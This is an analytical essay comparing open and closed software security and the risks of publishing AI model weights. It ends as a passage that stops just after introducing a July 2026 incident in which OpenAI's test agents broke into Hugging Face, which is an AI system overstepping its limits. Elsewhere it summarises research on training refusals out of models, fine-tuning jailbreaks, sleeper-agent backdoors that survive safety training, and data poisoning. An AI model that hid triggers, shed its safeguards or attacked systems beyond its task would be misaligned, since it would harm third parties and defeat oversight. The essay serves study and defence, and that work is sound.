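Anderson roughly compared Windows and GNU/Linux, which each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year in the early 2000s. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so if users do the testing, it should have been 10 to 20 times more reliable. It wasn't, and he inferred that GNU/Linux made up the difference through better code or more effective testing. This inference relies heavily on the number of users being a good measure of testing, and on reported flaws being a good measure of actual ones.

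In 2009 Guido Schryen, an information systems researcher, made a more systematic comparison of published vulnerabilities in eight open source and nine closed source packages, including operating systems, browsers and databases. In half of his comparisons the open source packages had shorter gaps between disclosures, and in the rest he found no difference. He found no significant difference in severity. In 14 of the 17 packages, the number of known flaws rose at a steady rate or a series of steady rates. K/t predicts a slowdown if testing is steady and the code stays the same. Schryen's result is only weak evidence against this, because developers kept adding new code.

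More vulnerability disclosures could mean worse code or more people looking, so repair times are easier to interpret than counts. Ashish Arora and colleagues studied several years of disclosures in the early 2000s and found that open source suppliers released fixes faster. Public disclosure also made a supplier about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Schryen, however, concluded from his own data on fixes that a supplier's policy mattered more than whether its code was open.

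Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in other organisations' products, provides perhaps the cleanest comparison. It sent suppliers 376 reports between 2019 and 2021, all with the same 90-day deadline. Linux developers took 25 days on average to fix a flaw, compared with 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. The Linux figure somewhat overstates the advantage of openness, because phone and server owners have to wait for someone to package and send them the fix. In the open source engine of Apple's Safari browser, fixes were public for an average of about two months before users received them.

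Overall, these studies modestly support the claim that open projects fix flaws faster, but they provide almost no evidence that open projects start with fewer flaws.

### What security-focused communities do

The Heartbleed bug and the xz backdoor both affected open-source projects that had too few people and lacked routine checks. Advocates of open development want communities that put security first, which differ from these projects in a few practices that take substantial resources.

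One way to get public code reviewed is to pay someone to read it. Mozilla paid the Berlin firm Cure53 to audit curl, a widely used tool for transferring data (Cure53, 2016). An audit adds hours of testing by people who are trying to break the program, including its dull parts. It covers only the code as it was at the time, so a project needs another audit after large changes.

OpenBSD, a free operating system, has had a team auditing its code file by file since 1996. It also switches off most services by default, so a flaw in one of them does not expose every user. After Heartbleed, its developers forked OpenSSL and deleted about 90,000 lines in the first week.

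Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested whether this approach works by tracing OpenBSD's reported vulnerabilities over seven and a half years. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer flaws in the oldest code as it aged. But finding half of those flaws took at least 2.6 years, even though OpenBSD is one of the most carefully audited systems in existence. This fits Anderson's picture of slow, steady gains.

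Reproducible builds deal with a different problem, which is that people read source code but run a compiled program. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and can check that the published program matches it. An attacker who breaks into the build system can't alter the program unnoticed. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, describes such an attack in December 2024 on Ultralytics, an open source computer vision project, after which four releases had to be withdrawn.

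Reproducible builds alone would not have stopped the xz backdoor, because part of it was in the archive that Jia Tan released and missing from the public repository. Anyone who compiled that archive would have reproduced the backdoor. Developers also have to check that the archive matches the repository, and somebody has to review what the repository contains.

Formal verification offers the strongest assurance. Researchers write a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, and a computer checks every step. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the rest. Its developers finished their main proof in 2009. They needed about 200,000 lines of proof for roughly 8,700 lines of code, and they assumed that the hardware and some other components worked properly. Linux has tens of millions of lines, so nobody is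 likely to verify it this way soon, but an implant's firmware could be small enough.

The seL4 kernel was proprietary when its developers proved it correct, and its owners did not make it open source until 2014. A closed company can therefore verify its code as well as an open one can. Publication lets everyone else rerun the proof and, just as important, read the specification and decide whether it covers what they care about.

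GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android, combines several of these habits. It supports only phones with strong security hardware. Users can compile the system themselves, sign it with their own key and lock the phone to that key, which is close to what Acton wanted. GrapheneOS also offers optional early updates with security fixes, but it has to withhold the source code for those fixes until an industry embargo ends. It accepts a few months of secrecy so that users who choose these updates are protected sooner.

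### AI that finds flaws in bulk

Until recently, the main limit on software security was the number of people able and willing to look for flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks these partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity. In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

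Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open source projects itself. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic (2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. The proportion of useful findings is lower, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and flaws that the projects' maintainers don't intend to fix as confirmed. Maintainers have had far less success repairing the flaws. The May figures below come from a notice by Openwall (2026), which quoted an earlier version of Anthropic's count.

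| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open source projects notified | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, the total number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. The gap somewhat overstates the danger, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some are probably false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In May, the gap could also be explained partly by how recent most reports were. That explanation is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about three in five of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later, unless many were duplicates or Anthropic missed many fixes.

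### The load on maintainers

Curl's experience shows how much work such reports can take. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended its bug bounty in January after nearly seven years, 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. People had been using AI to send him large amounts of junk. The reports improved from March, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), but there were more of them. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he said that more than one a day arrived in May, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had begun to worry about his working hours.

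Good reports are in some ways more of a burden than bad ones, because a maintainer can't dismiss them. Many still turn out to be minor. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reviewed 45 findings from one AI scan and accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. One was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Mythos Preview found a single vulnerability in curl, which is roughly what K/t predicts for a program that people have tested hard for decades. This suggests that the very large totals come largely from code that had received less attention.

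Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he wrote that the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up, and no worried company bought a contract. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

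Maintainers elsewhere face similar pressure. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Those who ran projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that nearly a third of proposed code changes were low quality or AI-generated, and they worried more about burnout than about the code.

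Projects cope much better if someone first sorts the findings and supplies a fix. GitHub and Microsoft tried this on six open source projects. According to Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), they reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* gives the starting number as 9,791 and adds that every report came with a proposed fix and that developers had dealt with 55 of the 99 by mid-November. OpenAI runs a similar programme, Patch the Planet. Maintainers had accepted 458 of its 661 patches, according to *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit e programeve*, an Albanian news article based on CyberScoop's reporting. Both programmes probably chose cooperative projects, so other projects may do less well.

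Closed companies seem to find it easier to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic says businesses used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 in three weeks. It explains that they were fixing their own code, whereas open source fixes usually depend on volunteers. But Firefox is open source, and Mozilla, which has paid engineers, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of it while testing Mythos Preview. Staffing explains these differences better than the licence does, although open projects are much more likely to be short of staff.

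### Which of Anderson's quantities AI changes

If AI speeds up testers and attackers equally, and testers work the same hours as before, the average time an attacker needs to find a flaw doesn't change. A model can do in a night what would take a person months, which raises the effective testing time, t. Suppose AI makes everyone 100 times faster. Testers who repeat their 1,000 hours with its help do the equivalent of 100,000 hours of unaided testing. The attacker is also 100 times faster, so the average time to find a flaw is still 1,000 hours, and the speed-up cancels for the same reason λ did.

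The AI speedup cancels out only after defenders have used it to test their code. If attackers get the AI first, they face code that has had only the original 1,000 hours of testing, and they find a flaw in ten hours. This is the reason for giving defenders early access, and it means that who may use such models, and when, matters more than how fast the models are.

The calculation also assumes that developers fix every flaw as soon as they find it, and the 2026 figures undermine this assumption most. Testing adds to t only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. If nobody had fixed any of the newly found flaws, the attacker would still need only ten hours. AI has therefore moved the bottleneck from finding flaws to fixing them, and the two kinds of project differ at this stage mainly in how many people they can put to work.

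Open projects also usually publish fixes before most users can install them. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn the clues in these fixes into working attacks, which makes it less useful to keep a flaw secret while developers prepare a release. He wants projects to patch and release faster. curl has instead given up secrecy for flaws of low or medium severity, and since 26 October Stenberg has insisted that people report them publicly.

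Closed software may lose some of its protection too. Attackers without the source have to work from the compiled program, which is slow, and this delay is much of what λ measures. If AI becomes good at reading compiled programs and λ falls from 10 to 2, the figure for the closed company in the third row of the earlier table drops from 10,000 hours to 2,000. Most of the published evidence concerns programs whose source is available, so nobody outside the laboratories can say how far λ has fallen.

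AI might help defenders by making them more likely to find the same flaws as attackers. Rescorla's bleak conclusion depended on the two groups finding different flaws. If both run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same ones, so more repairs will remove flaws that attackers would have found. There are already hints of this. Anthropic lowered some of its November totals after discovering that many of its reports duplicated others, and Stenberg expected more duplicates than usual when curl reopened. Such overlap would strengthen the case for looking for flaws early and fixing them quickly in both open and closed projects.

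K could rise or fall. Code that developers scan before release should start with fewer flaws, but the tools that scan code also let people write it faster than anyone can review it, and Anderson expected newly added code to cause most of a system's failures.

The change in t still helps a small open project, such as the decoder of an implant with a few hundred users, because few people would ever have read its code and a model can now do much of the reading. The project would still need somebody who understands the code well enough to judge the model's findings and make repairs without disrupting a patient's speech.

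## What changes when the weights of an AI model are published

A decoder can misbehave even if its code has been carefully reviewed, because its weights determine most of what it does. The case for public code depends on readers understanding what they find, users installing fixes, and programs keeping their protections after release. These conditions often do not hold for weights, and the publisher can also no longer see how people use them.

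### Reading and repairing a model

The Heartbleed bug was a missing check on the length of a message. Once an engineer had found the right lines of code, the error and its fix were clear. A model's weights are a huge list of numbers with no such lines. If a decoder sometimes dropped the word "not" from a patient's sentences, someone who opened the file would see only those numbers, most of which also help to decode other words.

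Researchers learn about a model mainly by running it, and they can try only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs. Having more people examine a model means more testing, and outsiders can test even a closed model through its API. With the weights, they can also observe the model's internal activity while it runs. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in this activity that correspond to particular concepts, and they can sometimes change a model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing a pattern. Nobody can yet use these patterns to predict everything a large model will do.

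Repairs are also harder. OpenSSL's developers fixed Heartbleed by changing a small amount of code. A model's developer usually has to train it further, check that nothing else got worse and publish a new file, while the old file stays in circulation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer can ask download sites to stop offering a model but cannot revoke existing copies, which people can pass directly to each other. In early 2023 Meta tried to limit its LLaMA model to approved researchers, but the weights soon circulated more widely.

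Old copies of OpenSSL also stayed in use after Heartbleed, but server owners wanted the patch because the flaw put them at risk. A criminal has no reason to install a version of a model that refuses more requests. New versions can therefore protect honest users from a model's mistakes, but they do little to stop dishonest users from harming others with an old version.

A developer can never take a model back after publishing its weights. That is a good reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, since the developer can still publish six months later. However, people who would have used the model in the meantime lose out. Permanence is an advantage for a patient who depends on a model. If Casey Harrell had his decoder's weights and a computer that could run them, no company could retire the model he speaks with.

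### Safeguards and monitoring

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so people who have the weights can train it away for a small fraction of the original training cost. Developers who adapt a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also defend against misuse by checking requests and answers with separate programs, looking for patterns of abuse and banning customers. A downloaded model comes without these defences, and the developer doesn't see what people do with it, though Kapoor and colleagues think cloud companies that host one might agree to some monitoring.

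They also warn against assuming that closed services are safe. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, so a company's filters will either miss some attackers or obstruct some defenders. Some companies let customers train a closed model further. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues used such a service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions 99% of the time, with training data that passed inspection.

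### What outsiders gain

Published weights let outsiders check a developer's claims without its help. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that its developer could not have trained on. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, but CAISI found that it was about eight months behind. On CAISI's overall scale, where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. At that gap, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed roughly one time in fifteen on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

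For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model and ran it on its own servers. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On an unpublished test of translating programs between languages, GLM-5.2 scored about 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. CAISI also tested closed American models with some of their safeguards switched off, but this required access that ordinary customers don't have.

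Published weights help other researchers too. Closed companies regularly retire models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Their filters can also interfere with legitimate studies, such as simulations of how people behave online, including abuse. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patients' records don't have to leave the hospital. Kapoor and colleagues add that developers can adapt open models to neglected languages and that no single company decides what every model may say.

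### Checking how a model was made

Someone who downloads a model can confirm that it is the published file, but this doesn't show how the developer made it. Without the training data, outsiders can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or whether the answers were in that data. They also can't tell whether a bias came from the data or from a later stage. They would have to train the model again to check that the data and code produced the weights.

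Repeating the training of a large model is expensive. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Even someone who paid for a second run would rarely get an identical file, because thousands of chips working together add up numbers in a slightly different order each time. People can therefore normally compare only how the two models behave, whereas a reproducible build lets them compare two programs bit by bit.

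Hidden behaviour could survive all of this. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it.

Reading the training data may not reveal such a trigger either. Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when the prompt contained a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger ones trained on far more text. An inspector would have to find those 250 documents among many millions.

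Training data can look harmless even to someone who reads all of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second copy of the model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models were different kinds, so outsiders would also need to know which model had generated the data.

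Openness is still useful despite these results. When a developer publishes everything, inspectors have many more chances to notice something wrong, and an implant's decoder is usually small enough for a hospital or university to retrain. For the largest models, though, publishing the weights, data and code is far from proof that the model is safe.

### The marginal-risk framework

Whether a developer should publish a model depends partly on how much it would add to what criminals can already do. Kapoor and colleagues call this added risk the marginal risk and assess it in six steps. One of their examples is the use of AI to find flaws in software, for which they gave these answers in early 2024.

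1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to discover flaws that they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws automatically, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Software makers can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws and build systems in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
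4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in finding flaws with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Defenders can use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems than an intruder does.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and invest in using them, and that stronger models wouldn't upset the balance.

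They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps gave a very different result for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models, many of which ran on an ordinary laptop, had made these images much easier to produce, and victims had already suffered. The framework therefore doesn't always favour publication. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

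Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models in the near future might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could achieve many of the benefits of openness in other ways. They also doubted that the usual argument for open software applied, because flaws in a model are harder to fix and users may not adopt the fixes. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the paper's discussion of cyberattacks didn't establish how much risk already existed or show that open models would add to it. They accepted that this didn't make the paper's conclusion wrong.

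Their disagreement is largely about who has to produce evidence. The best evidence of added harm is actual misuse, which comes only after release, when nobody can withdraw the model. Requiring that evidence is reasonable when a model is slightly better than those people can already download. Seger and colleagues have the stronger argument when a model is far better, because there is no similar release to learn from.

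### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as an attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the company gave the model web browsing and tasks related to creating threats. For cybersecurity, it had the model write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

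The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards. It might have added slightly to the biological capability already available from other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored at or near the modified model's level on most of the biology tests.

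This test is much more informative than checking how often the original model refuses, because it assumes that attackers will alter the weights. OpenAI's staff also had better training tools than most criminals. But the company was judging its own product and could use only the methods it had in 2025. People can apply later methods to the same weights indefinitely.

Comparing each new open model only with existing ones can hide a gradual increase in what attackers can do. If each release gave attackers 10% more capability than the last (an invented figure), every release would look minor, but after ten of them attackers would have about 2.6 times the capability they started with. A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in a given year, would expose this increase. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on release day doesn't settle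 how much harm follows, since users go on modifying the model. It recommends agreed triggers for retesting.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Attempts to make refusals harder to remove have mostly disappointed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two prominent defences in 2024 and found that small changes in how they ran the attack could defeat both. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists 16 unsolved problems, from the choice of training data to tracking models after release. One of the studies it cites found that when several models are merged, bad behaviour from just one of them can spread to the combined model.

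Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers built a filter that removed text related to biological threats, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Earlier safeguards had usually failed after a few dozen steps of training meant to undo them. The filtered models held up well for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the missing subject. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

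A model that never learned a piece of information can't reveal it, even after its refusals are removed. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small by current standards. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because finding software flaws depends on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for ordinary programmers.

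### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

If safeguards don't last and filtering doesn't remove cyber skills, defenders depend on reaching a given level of capability before it becomes public. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured this lead. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones requiring ten years of security experience. It also ran models ten times each on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines where a 32-step attack would take a human expert around 20 hours.

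GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in the test, matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on the network it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap could be a little smaller. Barry made a separate estimate for Epoch AI, using GLM-5.2's successor, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

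| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Barry, Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6–7 months |

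AISI measured a wider gap, of six to ten months, through most of 2025. CAISI also found little progress in November 2025, when the leading Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. But AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the sudden advance that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The length of the lag depends on how it is measured. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April, so the delay was less than four months. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, the best of which finished the whole attack in six or seven of ten attempts. The evaluators also gave Kimi K3 41 recent flaws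 in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. It did not gain full control of the program through any of them, while the strongest models did so through about 20.

Safeguards barely affected these results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. Open models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

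These results change the 2024 answers about finding software flaws. Open models can now do part of the work, though in July they still failed at the hardest stage. The clearest evidence from real attacks is for a simpler use of AI, finding systems left exposed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost largely to hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

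The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems among the attackers' targets, and cites a count of 8,105 machines running such frameworks. Some of those machines probably belong to legitimate testers. So the marginal risk in late 2026 seems to come mainly from more attacks at lower cost. Nobody has shown how much of that risk would disappear without open models, because some attackers would switch to the resellers.

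### How defenders can use the delay

Closed models have advanced again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so these results don't show that the models could already defeat a capable security team.

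AISI had the models' safeguards switched off, and anyone with an equally capable open-weight model could do the same. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, a comparable one would arrive between January and April 2027.

That leaves little time for repairs. According to Project Zero's figures, Microsoft took an average of 83 days to fix a flaw, and Linux developers took 25. If they learned of a flaw on the first day of a four-month lag, Microsoft's customers would have about five weeks to install the fix, and Linux users would have about three months. Many open source projects are much slower than either, judging by how many of the flaws Anthropic had reported by May apparently still had no patch in November.

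The delay therefore helps only defenders who can use the stronger closed models early and have people ready to act on the results. They need to scan their own software, fix the flaws an outsider could reach, and get the fixes installed before a comparable open model appears. After that, they need to work even faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes NCSC advice to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

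Much of the useful work doesn't require finding new flaws. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual review began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Organisations can take unnecessary services off the internet, replace passwords with passkeys, and practise isolating and restoring systems after an attack. They can also disconnect old equipment that nobody can patch, since more time wouldn't make it safe. Someone could shorten the lag without warning by stealing a closed model or training a new one on its answers, so defenders should plan for four months or less.

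## What secrecy protects and what it hides

Defenders get a few months' warning of new attacks only because the leading companies keep their strongest models private. Advocates of open development need to account for this benefit. But a company that keeps its model private usually also decides what outsiders hear about its accidents and missed warnings, and an attack by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 showed how much that control can matter.

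### The case for waiting

Some discoveries help attackers much more than defenders. If someone publishes a flaw in a web server, its owner can switch the server off until a fix arrives, but a patient can't easily switch off the implant they speak through. If only a surgeon could replace the faulty part, publication might leave the patient exposed for months. A published method for making a pathogen more dangerous could take years to counter.

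Even when a fix is easy, the maker needs time to prepare it. As an invented example, suppose a flaw affects 1,000 machines and the maker needs 60 days to repair it. If the finder publishes the flaw at once, attackers can use it for all 60 days, which comes to 60,000 machine-days of exposure. If the finder tells only the maker, and there is a 10% chance that attackers already know, the expected exposure falls to 6,000 machine-days.

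| What happens | Days until the fix | Chance that attackers know | Expected exposure, in machine-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finder publishes at once | 60 | 100% | 60,000 |
| The finder tells only the maker | 60 | 10% | 6,000 |
| The same, but attackers have similar AI tools | 60 | 50% | 30,000 |
| The finder tells only the maker, who delays | 600 | 10% | 60,000 |

In the last row, the maker's delay cancels the benefit of secrecy. In practice a shorter delay would be enough, because the chance that somebody else finds the flaw grows with time. The third row may become the usual case as attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code. Secrecy would still help, but fast repairs would matter more.

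A company that never publishes a model can also withdraw it. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible and restricted access to it. Companies also catch some misuse by monitoring their closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts.

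### Secrecy with an end date

Security researchers use coordinated disclosure, which keeps most of these benefits and limits the harm from delay. The researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker, and they agree on a publication deadline. The maker prepares a fix, and the researcher publishes the details once users have had time to install it, or when the deadline passes.

In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He worked secretly with many suppliers, who released their fixes together on 8 July. He planned to explain the flaw a month later, but the details leaked within two weeks. The flaw had stayed secret long enough for the suppliers to finish their fixes, but not for everyone to install them.

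Google's Project Zero has fixed rules for how long it keeps software flaws secret. Suppliers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If a supplier meets the 90-day deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. In 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw to the supplier, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, while still withholding the details of the flaw.

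OpenAI did something similar with a flaw its agents had exploited in another company's software. It first said only that it had reported the flaw to the supplier, and named the product a week later (OpenAI, 2026).

This works because somebody other than the maker knows about the flaw and can publish it. When an AI company discovers that its own model behaves dangerously, nobody outside the company knows, and no deadline forces the company to share what it found.

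### How well closed companies protect their models

Secrecy can keep a model away from dangerous people only if the company prevents them from stealing the weights. A 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues covers how to do this. It identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose head co-wrote the report.

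| Level | The attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a group working towards SL5, estimated that most leading laboratories had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have been starting on SL4 and some were much lower. This was an informal judgement based on her dealings with the companies, and it is now more than a year old. In May 2026 her group published a first version of requirements for SL5, the top level, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), but the standard doesn't show which companies meet it.

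If her estimate was about right, closed development kept model weights from ordinary criminals but not reliably from a determined state. That would be bad for the public, because a state that stole a model would have little reason to share it. A hostile intelligence service could run the model without safeguards, while outsiders would still be unable to inspect it.

Algorithmic insights, the methods that make training more effective, are also worth stealing. A later RAND report considers them harder to protect than weights because parts of them are spread across so many people and documents. Thiergart makes a similar point about size, since a valuable secret may be only a few lines of code, while a large model's weights take up a great deal of storage.

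Someone can also misuse a closed model without stealing anything. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says a handful of people from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the April day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that they reportedly still had access about two weeks later. They don't seem to have used it for attacks. Because they never had the weights, Anthropic could still shut them out once it found them, an advantage it would lose if the weights leaked.

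### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also learn from a closed model by asking it questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but using it on somebody else's model without permission is a way around secrecy.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

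| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use |

The total is over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 700 per account. That is not unusual for one busy customer, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and near-identical questions. Commercial resellers made this harder by mixing the traffic with ordinary requests and replacing accounts as Anthropic banned them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

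The accusation is plausible and detailed, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic relied on account records and internet addresses that only it and some partners hold. Anthropic also competes with the three companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded by publication.

Anthropic also claims that the rapid progress of such laboratories depends to a significant extent on copying American models. The number of exchanges doesn't establish this, because nobody can tell from a count how much worse a laboratory's models would have been without them. DeepSeek made fewer than 1% of the exchanges. Still, a company that sells access to a useful model can't completely prevent customers from learning from it, but it can make copying slower and more expensive, which helps defenders if they use the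 time.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could attack software, with many of the models' usual safeguards switched off. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text, called a flag.

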